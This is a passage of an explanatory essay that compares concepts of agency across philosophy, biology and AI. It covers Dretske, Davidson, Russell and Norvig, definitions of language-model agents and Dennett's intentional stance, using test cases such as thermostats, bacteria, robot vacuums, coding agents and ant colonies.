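# What Makes Something an Agent: Organisms, Robots, Software and Groups

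## The question and seven cases that test an answer

An agent is a system that acts, and agency is the capacity to act. Philosophers, economists, biologists and computer scientists have applied the two words to people, bacteria, plants, thermostats, robots, computer programs, ant colonies and companies. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the earliest recorded English use of "agent" is in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, where it meant a force capable of acting on matter. Chemists who speak of a bleaching agent still mean something close to that. In this broad sense agency is nearly everywhere, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* points out, because any two things in causal contact act on each other. Rain acts on a roof just as a roofer does. Separating agents from other things requires a narrower sense, and several are in use. Some define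 an agent only by its observable behavior, while others set requirements for what happens inside it.

### Doing and happening

A laboratory rat presses a lever to get food. On another occasion, a scientist takes hold of the rat's paw and pushes it down on the lever. The paw may travel along the same path both times, but only the first movement is something the rat does rather than something that happens to it. The philosopher Fred Dretske drew this contrast in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*, and Lockery and Stich (1989) describe it in detail in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*. For Dretske, the difference is where the movement's cause lies. When the rat presses the lever, a salient part of the cause is a state or event inside the rat, and when the scientist pushes the paw, the salient cause is outside the rat. He reserved the word "behaviour" for the whole process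 in which an internal state C causes a movement M, so the movement alone is only the visible product of behaviour.

The inner cause can itself be the effect of something outside the animal. In a typical experiment, a light goes on, the light produces a perceptual state in the rat, and that state causes the paw to move.

Many things behave by this test. Lockery and Stich describe a house where the garage door opens automatically when the day gets warm. The rising temperature bends a metal strip in a thermostat, which closes a circuit and sends current to the door's motor. As with the rat, an event in the environment leads to an internal state, which leads to a movement. This sequence doesn't explain why the thermostat is connected to the garage door instead of the furnace. Perhaps the owner wanted to let the dog out in warm weather, or wired it up as a joke. Dretske called an account of the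 strip and the circuit a triggering explanation, and an account of why the wires run where they do a structuring explanation. The rat and the garage door can share a pattern of triggering but differ in how they came to have it. A person with a plan wired the door, whereas the rat was trained. Food follows a press of the lever only while the light is on, and an inner state that accompanies the light gradually comes to cause the press.

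Grammar doesn't reliably show whether something acted or something happened to it. In *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), a collection of papers published from 1963 onwards, the American philosopher Donald Davidson found no grammatical test that separates the two. "I drugged the sentry" and "I contracted malaria" have the same form, but only the first reports an action. Biologists write that a species "goes" extinct, though extinction is something that happens to it. An internal cause doesn't settle every case either, at least for people. Blinking, coughing and sweating all have causes inside the body, but Davidson lists them among the events that may or may not be actions, depending on facts that the verb doesn't specify.

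### Four concepts of agent

Philosophers of biology can choose among at least four concepts to explain what they mean by calling an organism an agent. Most of these concepts originated in other fields.

A minimal agent is anything that does something, in Dretske's sense that the immediate cause of what happens lies within it. Beating hearts, dividing cells, swimming bacteria, swarming insects and many machines are minimal agents, but a species is not. The concept was not meant to identify anything special about organisms.

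In artificial intelligence, an intelligent agent is a system that senses its environment and changes its behaviour in response, as a plant does when it grows towards the light. The system must be flexible, meaning that it does not always do the same thing, but a fixed set of responses to current stimuli is enough. More elaborate agents learn, pursue goals or plan ahead. Practically every organism is an intelligent agent in this sense, and so are the vertebrate immune system, individual cells, thermostats and much software.

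Economists use "rational agent" in another sense, to mean an agent whose choices maximise its utility. They intend this as a claim about the pattern of its choices, not about its psychology. Suppose a pigeon chooses maize over wheat and wheat over peas. The condition called transitivity requires that it also choose maize over peas. If the pigeon can rank every pair of options and its rankings are all transitive, then for any finite set of options there is a function u, assigning a number to each, such that the pigeon prefers x to y exactly when u(x) > u(y). The pigeon chooses as if it were maximising u, though it need not compute u or anything else. Researchers have tested whether rats, pigeons and insects meet such conditions, and the concept could apply to any organism that chooses between alternatives, such as a butterfly choosing a plant on which to lay its eggs.

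The most demanding of the four is the intentional agent, whose behaviour results from its beliefs, desires and intentions. A woman who walks to the kitchen because she wants a drink and believes there is one in the fridge is an agent in this sense. Researchers who study animal minds disagree about how far the concept extends beyond humans. Some apply it only to our own species, while others include a wide range of vertebrates.

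### The standard account of action

When philosophers write about action they usually have the intentional concept in mind, and the account most of them start from is Davidson's. In his paper of 1963 he held that whoever acts for a reason has two things: a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind, which may be anything from a passing urge to a moral principle, and a belief that the action is of that kind. He called the pair the agent's primary reason and claimed that it causes the action. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson’s “Actions, Reasons, and Causes”*, sets the claim out as a condition. If A does x intentionally, then for some property F:

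1. A has a pro attitude towards actions that are F;
2. A believes that doing x is F;
3. this attitude and this belief cause A to do x.

The third clause was the controversial one in 1963, when many philosophers thought that a reason makes sense of an action without causing it. Davidson replied that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. A man may want to annoy his neighbour and know that mowing the lawn at seven will annoy him, but mow at seven only because he expects rain at eight. In his own eyes, spite would have justified the mowing as well as the weather did. On Davidson's view, the weather was his reason because expecting rain caused him to mow.

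People also do things without meaning to, and Davidson accounted for this by separating an event from its descriptions. A man flips a switch, turns on the light and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are three descriptions of one action, which he did intentionally under the first two but not the third. For Davidson, an event is someone's action if that person did it intentionally under at least one description. In another of his examples, a man spills a cup of coffee believing it is tea. Spilling the coffee is his action, because he meant to spill what was in the cup. If someone jogs his hand instead, he is not the agent of the spill, because he didn't intend it under any description.

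The three clauses are necessary for intentional action but, as Davidson knew, not sufficient. He imagined a climber who is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and knows that loosening his grip would rid him of both. The thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His attitude and belief together cause the movement, yet he has not let go of the man intentionally. The natural repair is to require that the attitude and belief cause the action "in the right way", but, as Speaks says, it is then difficult to spell out what that means. A murderous climber might have the same desire and belief, open his hand in the same way, and differ from the nervous one only in how the desire and belief cause the movement.

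So the standard account does make a claim about what agents are like inside. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a being that can act intentionally must have "the right functional organization", meaning that its desires, beliefs and intentions would cause the right movements in the right way. Most philosophers who hold the theory also think these states must really exist in the agent and have contents, and that the agent must be able to combine them as premises in practical reasoning.

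That is why the account leaves out most organisms. A bacterium swimming up an oxygen gradient has no belief about where the oxygen is. Chemistry and mechanics fully explain its movement. Davidson himself excluded every animal but humans, because he thought that having beliefs requires language. Others ascribe beliefs and desires to an animal wherever this best explains its behaviour. Even then, it can be hard to say whether an animal has a desire with content or only a drive. But no reasonable relaxation of the requirements for having beliefs and desires will bring in bacteria or plants.

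One can accept this result and say that talk of bacterial agency is a figure of speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy favours a milder response, which treats the standard theory as a theory of one central kind of agency and allows for more basic kinds. That seems better, since the rat's lever press differs from the scientist's push whether or not rats have beliefs. But it leaves the basic kinds undefined, and bacteria, robots and colonies would have to belong to one of them to be agents.

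### What the word could tell us

Two rooms stay at twenty degrees all week. In one, a thermostat turns on the heating whenever the air cools. In the other, a timer runs the heating on a schedule that somebody worked out beforehand from the weather forecast. As long as the forecast holds, nobody could tell the rooms apart by their thermometers. But in the room with the thermostat, the heating and the temperature depend on each other, while in the room with the timer, the temperature depends on the heating but the heating doesn't depend on the temperature. If someone opened a window in each room, only the thermostat would respond to the colder air. Replacing the thermostat's metal strip with an electronic sensor would change the material but keep the mutual dependence.

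A system's organisation is the way its parts and processes depend on one another, as distinct from its materials and its outward behaviour. Suppose someone learns only that a sealed box contains an agent. What does she now know about the organisation of its contents?

Some words would help her a great deal. If she is told that the box contains a steam engine, she can sketch the boiler and the piston and say how they depend on each other. If she is told that it contains a poison, she knows what the contents would do to her but little else, because arsenic, snake venom and carbon monoxide share an effect but no common structure. Whether "agent" is more like "steam engine" or "poison" is an open question, and the answer may vary with the concept of agent in use. She would not necessarily learn more about structure from a stricter concept. The economists' rational agent is much rarer than the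 minimal agent, but if she learns that a creature's choices are consistent, she learns only about its choices, which many different mechanisms could produce.

### Seven test cases

A dog moves itself, senses its surroundings, pursues goals, chooses, and keeps itself alive. People associate all of these features with agency, so nearly any definition of an agent will include dogs, which makes them a poor test of a definition. Seven other systems are better tests because each has only some of these features.

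The thermostat is the oldest example in the literature and is still hard to classify. It responds to the temperature and corrects departures from a set value, which is more than many definitions require, yet few people would call it an agent in ordinary conversation. Other people chose the set value and wired the device.

A candle flame has no sensor and no controls. Its heat melts the wax and vaporises what the wick draws up, and the vapour burns, supplying more heat. The flame therefore helps to maintain the conditions it needs to exist. People say the same of living things, and it is hard to state the idea so that it covers organisms but not candle flames.

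Another case is a bacterium swimming towards food. It swims in straight runs broken by random tumbles, and tumbles less often while the concentration of food is rising, so on average it moves towards the food. It has no nervous system and no picture of where it is going, but unlike the thermostat it has something at stake, because it will eventually die if it finds no food.

A robot vacuum cleaner steers around the furniture and drives back to its dock when its battery runs low. An onlooker could compare this to an animal going off to feed. It is hard to say how far the comparison holds, because an animal that stops feeding dies, whereas a vacuum cleaner with a flat battery stays intact until someone charges it.

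A language-model coding agent is a hard case at the other end of the scale. In this kind of program, a language model repeatedly chooses actions, such as opening a file, changing a line or running a test, and receives the results, until the task is done or the program stops. Programmers describe its behavior using the vocabulary of the standard account, such as plans and mistaken beliefs. On the realist view of belief, that description is justified only if the program has the right internal states, and it is far from obvious that it does. It is also unclear where the agent is, because the model may run on distant servers and handle many other people's tasks at the same time, while the files and the loop that calls the model are elsewhere.

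An ant colony sends foragers along efficient trails to food and redirects them when the food runs out, although no ant monitors the whole colony and the queen gives no orders. The ants are agents under most of the concepts above. Anyone who calls the colony an agent too has to explain what it does that the ants, taken together, do not.

A company raises the same problem as an ant colony, but its members are people. It signs contracts, owes money and can outlive its founders. Unlike ants, the people in it can say what it is trying to achieve, and they may privately be pursuing something else. They can also resign, or work for two companies at once. Philosophers disagree about whether such a group's actions reduce to those of its members, and anyone who applies the standard account to a company must decide whether the company itself, as distinct from its directors, can believe or want anything.

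## Robots and software: agents as systems that sense and act

In *Intelligent Agents*, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig (1995) define an agent as anything that can be viewed as sensing its surroundings through sensors and acting on them through effectors. The chapter comes from their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, and many later writers on AI repeat this definition or try to improve on it. A person senses with eyes and ears and acts with hands and legs, while a robot uses cameras and motors. For software, reading a file can count as sensing and writing one as acting.

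The definition is broader than the "intelligent agent" that philosophers of biology take from AI, because it doesn't require flexible behaviour. It also doesn't specify what lies between the sensors and the effectors, which the 1995 diagram of a generic agent shows as a question mark.

### The agent function and the agent program

Russell and Norvig call an agent's input at a given moment a percept, and everything it has perceived so far its percept sequence. The agent's action can depend on the whole sequence but not on anything it hasn't perceived. A list of all possible sequences, with the agent's action for each, therefore describes its behaviour completely. If P is the set of possible percepts, P* the set of finite sequences of them and A the set of actions, the list is a function f: P* → A. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* calls this the agent function. It is also known as the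 agent's policy. An experimenter could in principle discover it without opening the agent, by trying every sequence and recording the response. The agent program computes the function and runs on a physical machine.

They illustrate this with a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt. Otherwise it moves to the other square. A table of this agent function needs a row for every percept history, and there are 4^T histories of length T. The program that computes the function has three short rules and uses only the current percept.

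The square-root key on a calculator shows how different a function and its program can be. The function pairs each positive number with its square root, and engineers once looked up these pairs in long printed tables. The calculator finds the root of x without a table, using Newton's method. It starts with the guess z = 1 and repeatedly replaces z with z − (z² − x)/(2z) until z² is close enough to x. For x = 1.1, the guesses are 1, 1.05, 1.0488095 and 1.0488088, and the last is correct to seven decimal places.

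The same comparison can be made for a system that plans. Suppose a delivery robot receives one of ten signals at each of twenty steps. It can have any of 10 histories after one step, 100 after two, and so on, so a table with an action for every history needs

10 + 10² + … + 10²⁰ ≈ 1.1 × 10²⁰

entries. In general the number is the sum of |P|^t for t from 1 to T, where |P| is the number of possible percepts and T the number of steps. A machine writing a billion entries a second would take about 3,500 years to finish the robot's table.

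If somebody finished the table, two robots could have the same agent function but very different organisation. The first would run a short planning program that keeps a map, corrects it as signals arrive, searches it for the shortest route and takes the first step. The second would use the table, which its maker filled in by running the planner on every possible history and copying down the results. Nobody could tell the robots apart by feeding them signals and watching which way they go. But all the planner's actions depend on one map, so erasing a corridor from it would change what the robot does after every history in which it would have used that corridor. Erasing one entry from the table would change what the robot does after only one history.

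An agent function contains some information that the temperature of a room would not reveal. It distinguishes a thermostat from a heating timer, because the timer does the same thing however cold the room gets. But it describes only how outputs depend on inputs. How the internal parts depend on one another is a feature of the agent program, which the sense-and-act definition doesn't mention.

Russell and Norvig introduced the lookup table only to explain why nobody should build one. A table for chess would have at least 10^150 entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10^80 atoms. For an hour's driving by an automated taxi with one camera, the number of entries would have more than two hundred billion digits. No machine could store such a table or learn it from experience, and no designer could fill it in. Russell and Norvig still call the table-driven system an agent and grant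 that it does what its designer wants.

These numbers give a reason to expect that anything which copes with a complicated task has a more compact mechanism than a table. So being told that a system is an agent, and that its task is complicated, does reveal a little about its inside. But the complexity of the task does all the work in that inference. A thermostat's table has two entries, and a table with two entries is a perfectly good design. And once large tables are out of the question, a great variety of compact programs remains. Russell and Norvig describe four families: simple reflex agents, which respond only to the current percept; model-based reflex agents, which also keep track of parts of the world they can't currently sense; goal-based agents; and utility-based agents. The computer scientist Wooldridge, in *Intelligent Agents*, a 1999 textbook chapter that happens to have the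 same title, describes another four. His agents may prove theorems about what to do, map situations directly to actions, manipulate data structures that stand for beliefs, desires and intentions, or combine several layers of software. (Whether success across many tasks requires a system to contain a model of its surroundings is a question for theorems, not for the definition.)

Wooldridge also gives a formal version of the gap between behaviour and mechanism. Let S be the set of states of the environment, P the set of percepts, I the set of the agent's internal states and A the set of its actions. An agent with internal state then consists of three functions:

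- see: S → P, which turns the state of the environment into a percept;
- next: I × P → I, which updates the internal state;
- action: I → A, which selects an action.

Any agent of this kind has a behaviourally equivalent counterpart that consists of a single function from histories to actions. Wooldridge calls two agents behaviourally equivalent if they have exactly the same possible histories in every environment. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't reveal which internal states an agent has, or how one leads to the next.

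### What the definition was for

Russell and Norvig offered the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way of dividing the world into agents and everything else. In 1995 they applied it to a clock. Most clocks perceive nothing, so they are degenerate agents. If its owner flies from California to Australia, the clock doesn't reset itself, but it still acts rationally because it can't detect the journey. In a later edition they consider a calculator, which one could view as an agent that chooses to display "4" after someone types "2 + 2 =". They say this view would hardly help anyone understand the calculator, but they don't call it false.

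The broad definition suits designers, who have to describe a task before choosing a mechanism for it. Russell and Norvig recommend first specifying the performance measure (the standard of success), the environment, the actuators (their later word for effectors) and the sensors. For each percept sequence, a rational agent then selects the action expected to maximise the performance measure, given the evidence in the sequence and any knowledge the designer built in. Because the definition of "agent" doesn't favour one mechanism, designers can compare reflex programs, planners and learning programs against the same specification.

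The standard of success comes from outside the agent. Suppose a designer scores a vacuum cleaner by the amount of dirt it picks up in an eight-hour shift. A rational agent may then clean the floor, dump the dirt back on it and clean it again. A better measure might award one point for each clean square at each moment. Neither measure has to exist in the machine. Russell and Norvig note that a designer can judge an agent by a goal it doesn't represent, as with the square-root program. Their framework therefore applies whether or not a program has goals of its own.

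### Attempts to narrow the class

In the 1990s many programmers were building what they called software agents, and colleagues asked how these differed from ordinary programs. The computer scientist Carl Hewitt remarked that the question "what is an agent?" embarrassed this community just as "what is intelligence?" embarrassed mainstream AI. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, who reported the remark, feared that "agent" would become a "noise" term. They separated a weak notion from a stronger one. In the weak sense, an agent is a computer system with four properties:

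- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it communicates with other agents, and possibly people, in some language;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds to changes in good time;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuing goals and does not only respond.

This definition excludes bacteria, ant colonies and companies because they aren't computer systems. Most of the properties describe what a system does. The exception is the clause about control over internal state, which requires the system to have an internal state, though it can be of any kind.

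In the stronger sense, an agent has all of these properties and researchers also conceive of it, or implement it, using concepts that people normally apply to humans, such as belief, intention and obligation. A program implemented with beliefs and intentions contains data structures that play those parts, while a program that is only described in those terms may contain none. Wooldridge and Jennings quote Yoav Shoham, who observed that one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes we want it to. Shoham said this description "does not buy us anything", because everyone already understands the mechanism.

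In his later chapter, Wooldridge relaxed the requirements and defined an agent as a computer system that is situated in an environment and capable of autonomous action to meet its design objectives. He required reactivity, pro-activeness and social ability only of intelligent agents. Any control system can be an agent under this definition. His first two examples are a thermostat and xbiff, a small background program that checks for new email and changes an icon when some arrives.

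*Modeling Adaptive Autonomous Agents* (Maes, 1994) restricts the kind of environment an autonomous agent inhabits. The environment must be dynamic and unpredictable, and the agent tries to satisfy goals in it that vary with time. This excludes a program that solves a fixed puzzle, but not a thermostat with a lower setting for the night in a house where people open windows unpredictably.

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, pointed out that every program is an agent under Russell and Norvig's definition if receiving input counts as sensing and producing output counts as acting. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time, pursues its own agenda, and acts in ways that affect what it will sense later. A payroll program takes in data about the world and sends out payments, but it fails this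 definition because the payments wouldn't normally affect what it senses later, and because it stops after one run until someone calls it again. A spell checker that runs on request typically fails for the same reasons, while one that corrects mistakes as the user types might well qualify. Franklin and Graesser accepted that a bacterium and a thermostat also meet all the conditions, and they conceded that the resulting class was probably too large to be useful without further restrictions.

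### Testing the added clauses

Persistence, the requirement that an agent act over time, rules out a subroutine that runs once and returns a value, but it is easy to satisfy. A programmer could make a payroll program persistent by adding a few lines that keep it running and start the calculation on the last Friday of each month, without changing how it calculates wages.

The clause about an agent's own agenda excludes even less. Franklin and Graesser allow goals that someone else designed into the system, so a thermostat's set temperature can be its agenda. By the same reasoning, a payroll program has the agenda of paying the staff the right amounts. Wooldridge similarly points out that ordinary procedures are goal-directed in the sense that a programmer writes them to produce a certain result if certain conditions hold at the start. The clause would exclude far more if "own" meant that the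 agent must generate its agenda or have something at stake in it, but it would then exclude the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser explicitly count as an agent.

The last clause, about the effect of actions on later inputs, does narrow the class. A thermostat turns on the heating, the air warms up, and the thermostat senses the change. But if the thermostat that opens a garage door on warm days measures the temperature outdoors, opening the door doesn't change that temperature, so nothing the device does affects what it senses next. The same metal strip is therefore part of an agent when it is connected to the furnace but not when it is connected to the door. The clause requires a loop that runs through the system and its surroundings, but it puts almost no limit on what happens inside the system between sensing and acting.

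Whether a program's output affects its later input depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Many payroll programs save running totals for the tax year and read them again the following month. The output affects later input if the saved file counts as part of the environment, but not if it counts as part of the program.

Even together, the clauses don't exclude the lookup table. A table-driven robot can run all day, serve its designer's purposes, and change what it senses next whenever it moves. Requiring learning wouldn't exclude it either, if learning means a change in behaviour based on previous experience, as it does in Franklin and Graesser's list of optional properties. Because the table has a separate entry for every history, the robot can respond to a red light one way at first and another way after red lights have preceded collisions.

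Russell and Norvig object that such a robot has no autonomy, by which they mean that it relies on its designer's knowledge instead of its own experience. They contrast this sense of autonomy with a weaker one, in which a vehicle is autonomous if it has no driver. The stronger sense concerns where the entries in the robot's table came from, which nobody could discover by watching the robot. Dretske's structuring explanation of the garage door similarly concerns how the wires came to run where they do.

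Under Franklin and Graesser's definition, an agent can also contain other agents. Sumpy, a program that tidies a Unix file system, has components that move through directories, compress files, make backups and put the program to sleep when the computer is busy. Each component has its own sensors, actions and simple agenda, so each is an agent, and so is Sumpy as a whole. A program that counts as an agent may therefore be one integrated mechanism or several that run side by side.

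### Definitions for language-model agents

The word "agent" acquired another use when programmers began building applications around large language models. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, compares two papers from the same AI conference. In one, the agents are language models linked in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they are systems trained by trial and error on open-ended tasks such as hide-and-seek and finding treasure. Bent argues that when the word covers both, researchers can't tell whether a benchmark for "agents" tests what they are studying, and policymakers may adopt definitions that are already obsolete.

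Bent quotes two definitions that companies published in 2024. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described agents as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". LangChain, which makes software for building such systems, defined an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide an application's control flow, the order in which its steps run.

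Unlike the definitions of the 1990s, these two partly specify how the program works inside. Suppose two programs repair bugs. One always reads the error report, edits a file, runs the tests and stops. In the other, a language model looks at each result and chooses the next step. On an easy bug the two may take identical steps, but if the tests fail, the first program stops anyway, while the second can reopen the file. The definitions require this second kind of organisation, in which earlier results affect the next step through the model, but they leave open how the model chooses. A program that chose its steps in the same way using some other kind of software would not be an agent under either definition, because both require a language model.

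Other current definitions are based on performance or permission. Bent cites an advocacy group that uses two measures. The first, borrowed from OpenAI, is how far a system can adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments "with limited direct supervision". Systems with very different mechanisms could score equally well on it. The second is how far the system has authority to represent its user, which the user could increase by granting a permission, without any change to the code. Franklin and Graesser had already pointed out that "agent" can mean either one who acts or one who acts in place of another with permission. An estate agent is an agent in the second sense, and so, by the group's second measure, is software that may sign for its user.

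*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) finds the same emphasis in the recent literature. According to the paper, newer definitions mainly add that an agent can break a complex task into parts and carry it out with little human supervision. The paper also repeats an older complaint that many definitions of agents rely on undefined terms, such as "sensing", "action" and "goal".

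Bent proposes three stricter requirements. An agent must change its environment in a measurable and lasting way. It must pursue goals by planning several steps, which excludes purely reactive systems. It must also keep a representation of the state of its environment, update it, and use it to make decisions. Systems that meet all three requirements can then be ranked on five scales: environmental interaction, goal complexity, temporal coherence, learning and autonomy. Bent says the framework builds on Russell and Norvig, and credits them with defining an agent as something that operates autonomously, perceives, persists, adapts and pursues goals, though their sense-and-act definition requires much less.

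Bent's second and third requirements concern what is inside the system. They exclude the two-square vacuum cleaner, which neither plans nor remembers. They also seem to exclude the table-driven robot, though less clearly. That robot stores its past inputs and uses them to look up its next action, but it never uses them to work out what its surroundings are like, and all the planning took place before it was switched on.

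Miehling and colleagues at IBM Research define functional agency by three conditions. The system must generate actions that serve some objective, represent how actions relate to outcomes, and change its behaviour when that relation changes, to maintain its performance. If a robotic gripper's finger becomes less responsive, for instance, the controller should learn to compensate. The first and third conditions concern behaviour, and a large enough lookup table could meet them. The second, which they call an outcome model, concerns what is inside the system. They rank outcome models, from lowest to highest, as associations, knowledge of what an intervention would do, and the ability to imagine what would have happened otherwise. A thermostat has none, since its designer worked out the relation between heating and temperature in advance. An autonomous car has the second kind. They credit a language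 model with the first kind because it contains correlations between prompts and responses. This is generous, since a correlation between a prompt and a response needn't represent what the response will bring about.

Wissuchek and Zschech (2025), in *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems*, set aside mental representations so that they can assess artificial systems by what they do. They require an agent to have interactivity, autonomy, adaptability and normativity. By normativity they mean only that goals guide the system's behaviour, and people may supply those goals. Miehling and colleagues, citing the same earlier literature, reserve "normativity" for systems that generate their own goals. Wissuchek and Zschech conclude that systems based on large models meet all four conditions more fully than any earlier kind of AI. Part of their evidence for adaptability is that such models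 improve through continuous training. But companies carry out that training, and a coding agent isn't necessarily being trained while it works on a task.

In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper from the company Wyrde AI that reports no experiments, Ferreira (2026) explicitly claims that agency is a matter of organisation. He argues that a system can have a model, memory, tools, planning, goals and a feedback loop and still not be an agent in the full sense, because having the components doesn't determine how they work together. He says an agent must have all five of these elements: perception, intent (the commitments the system holds), an inference about what matters in the present situation, constraints on what it may do, and feedback that revises the others.

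This is closer to a criterion of organisation than anything else in the AI literature considered here, but it has a weakness. Ferreira says we never observe agency directly but infer it from patterns of behaviour over time, such as what a system notices and whether it adapts after failure. The planner and the table would show the same patterns, so either the table also has the five elements, and they don't describe a mechanism, or we can find out that it lacks them only by looking inside.

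Ferreira divides systems that pass the test into delegated and autonomous ones. A delegated system has a mandate, which is a person's revocable authorisation to act on their behalf. A coding agent that completes a task for a developer is delegated, while a program that plays games against itself is autonomous. Because the mandate is a relation between the program and a person, revoking it could move a system from one class to the other without changing how the system works.

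### The thermostat, the vacuum cleaner and the coding agent

The table below applies these definitions to three of the test cases. An asterisk marks a verdict that the authors themselves gave for that case or a closely similar one. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Requirement on the inside | Thermostat | Robot vacuum cleaner | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
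| Russell and Norvig | none | yes | yes* | yes |
| Wooldridge and Jennings, weak notion | some internal state | no | doubtful | mostly |
| Franklin and Graesser | none | yes* | yes | yes, while it runs |
| Anthropic and LangChain, 2024 | a language model chooses the steps | no | no | yes* |
| Bent | planning and an updated record of the environment | no | yes* | depends on the design* |
| Miehling and colleagues | a model of what actions bring about | no* | depends on the design | yes, to a degree* |
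| Wissuchek and Zschech | none | no | no, if it can't learn | yes* |
| Ferreira | five elements working together | no | doubtful | yes* |

Most of the newer definitions exclude the thermostat, but for different reasons: it has no language model, keeps no record of the room, has no model of what heating does, or doesn't learn. A more advanced thermostat could meet some of these requirements. Bent assigns the lowest level of temporal coherence to a smart home system that maintains temperature settings and remembers its user's recent preferences, though the system would not be an agent unless it also planned.

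The coding agent does best overall, with two reservations. Wooldridge and Jennings require agents to take the initiative, but a coding agent normally waits for a request, though it may then take many steps unprompted. Bent regards language models with tools as an edge case, whose agency depends on whether the particular system keeps a clear representation of its situation. In a typical coding agent, much of what carries over between steps is a transcript of earlier actions and results, which the surrounding program passes to the model each time. Whether the agent has a memory therefore depends on whether the agent includes that program.

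Whether a robot vacuum cleaner counts as an agent can depend on the model. A cheap one may drive until it bumps into something, turn and drive on. A more expensive one builds a map, records where it has cleaned and plots a course back to its dock. Bent's standard vacuum cleaner is of the second kind, and qualifies because it has a map, a memory of the charging station and simple strategies for navigating and recharging. The first kind would not qualify, because it only reacts. Miehling and colleagues would probably also separate the two, if the expensive robot uses its map to predict where a movement will take it. Both robots are agents under the sense-and-act definition and under Franklin and Graesser's, so neither definition distinguishes the robot with a map from the one without.

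## Agents as systems best predicted by their goals

Under Russell and Norvig's definition, anything that someone can view as sensing and acting is an agent, even if viewing it that way isn't useful. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett made usefulness the test in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it.

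### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett described three ways a chess player could predict a computer opponent's next move. In the physical stance, she applies the laws of nature to the machine's present state. This would work in principle, but there are far too many variables. In the design stance, she ignores the machine's materials and assumes that each part does its job. If she knows the program, she can then follow its instructions herself. In the intentional stance, she treats the computer as a rational player, works out the best move given the aims of chess and the information the computer has, and expects that move.

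Predictions from both the design stance and the intentional stance fail if a part breaks. Predictions from the intentional stance can also fail if the program is badly designed, because the computer may not choose the best move. But Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict from the design stance, so the intentional stance was the only practical one, even though it was the riskiest. The choice of stance also depends on the predictor's purpose. The computer's opponent takes the intentional stance, a programmer who wants to improve the program takes the design stance, and a repairman takes the physical stance. A thing is therefore an intentional system only in relation to someone's strategy for predicting it.

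In 1971 Dennett said that his definition did not require the computer really to have beliefs. In *True Believers* (1981) he went further, claiming that a system is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer" if the intentional strategy yields many reliable predictions of its behaviour. He placed this claim between two opposing views. Realists think that having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that a better science of the brain could confirm. Interpretationists think it is more like having style, which depends on what the observer cares about. Dennett held that beliefs are objective, but that only someone using the intentional strategy can discern them and only successful predictions can confirm them. Unlike Davidson's account, his does not require anyone to show that a belief caused a movement in the right way.

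To use the strategy, an observer ascribes to a system the beliefs it ought to have, which are roughly all the truths relevant to its interests that its experience has made available. She also ascribes the desires it ought to have, starting with survival, food and the absence of pain. If a mouse can see a cat at one hole and cheese at another, she expects it to go to the cheese. Dennett thought the strategy also worked for clams and, more modestly, for thermostats. He even applied it to apple trees, which can be more or less "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and to lightning, which an electrician told him always wants to find the best way to ground.

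### The rock that wants to roll downhill

One objection is that being an intentional system is trivial, because anyone can explain any object's behavior with beliefs and desires. If lightning has desires, it is hard to see what doesn't. We could say that a rock on a hillside wants to be as low as possible and believes that the way down is straight ahead. When it rolls, it does what a rational agent with that belief and desire would do, and when it stops against a tree, it has met an obstacle.

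The objection has an exact counterpart in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer a system's goal from its behaviour. Suppose that a reward function R gives a number to each state of the world. The value of a policy π is the total reward it can expect, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

V(π) = E[R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …]

A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value. If the reward R is zero in every state, every policy has a value of zero, so all policies are optimal. Any system, whether a rock, a chess champion or a machine that tosses coins, therefore pursues this goal perfectly.

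We can also define a trivial goal to fit any system's behavior. If the reward is 1 for doing exactly what a rock does and 0 for doing anything else, the rock is an ideal agent for that reward.

Dennett answers that the intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think that a system is well designed for some goal and when predicting it from its physics or design is impractical. Neither condition holds for a rock. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* uses a rock sliding down a slope as an example of where the physical stance works best, because gravity and friction are enough to predict its path precisely. Ascribing a desire to the rock does not improve the prediction.

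Dennett imagined a Martian who could predict human affairs from physics alone, and an Earthling who predicted them from people's beliefs and desires, a method he calls the intentional strategy. If a guest has promised to bring wine to dinner, the Earthling predicts that a bottle will arrive. The Martian can calculate the same result, but only by tracing the route the guest takes, which changes if she walks instead of driving or finds the first shop closed and has to try a second. In a passage quoted on Lancaster University's page *The intentional stance*, Dennett says the Earthling's success would seem marvellous to anyone without the intentional strategy. The strategy picks out a pattern that holds across many such physical changes, and a purely physical description misses it.

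The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, made the requirement stricter. He considered an animal that looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs. He thought it incredible that a single chemical or physiological explanation would cover exactly those behaviours, whereas the goal of getting food explains them all. A thermostat fails this "unity condition" because one simple mechanism explains everything it supposedly does to control the temperature. Unlike Dennett's test, Bennett's implies something about a system's internal workings, namely that several mechanisms produce the behaviour that a single goal explains.

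### Ten steps towards the food

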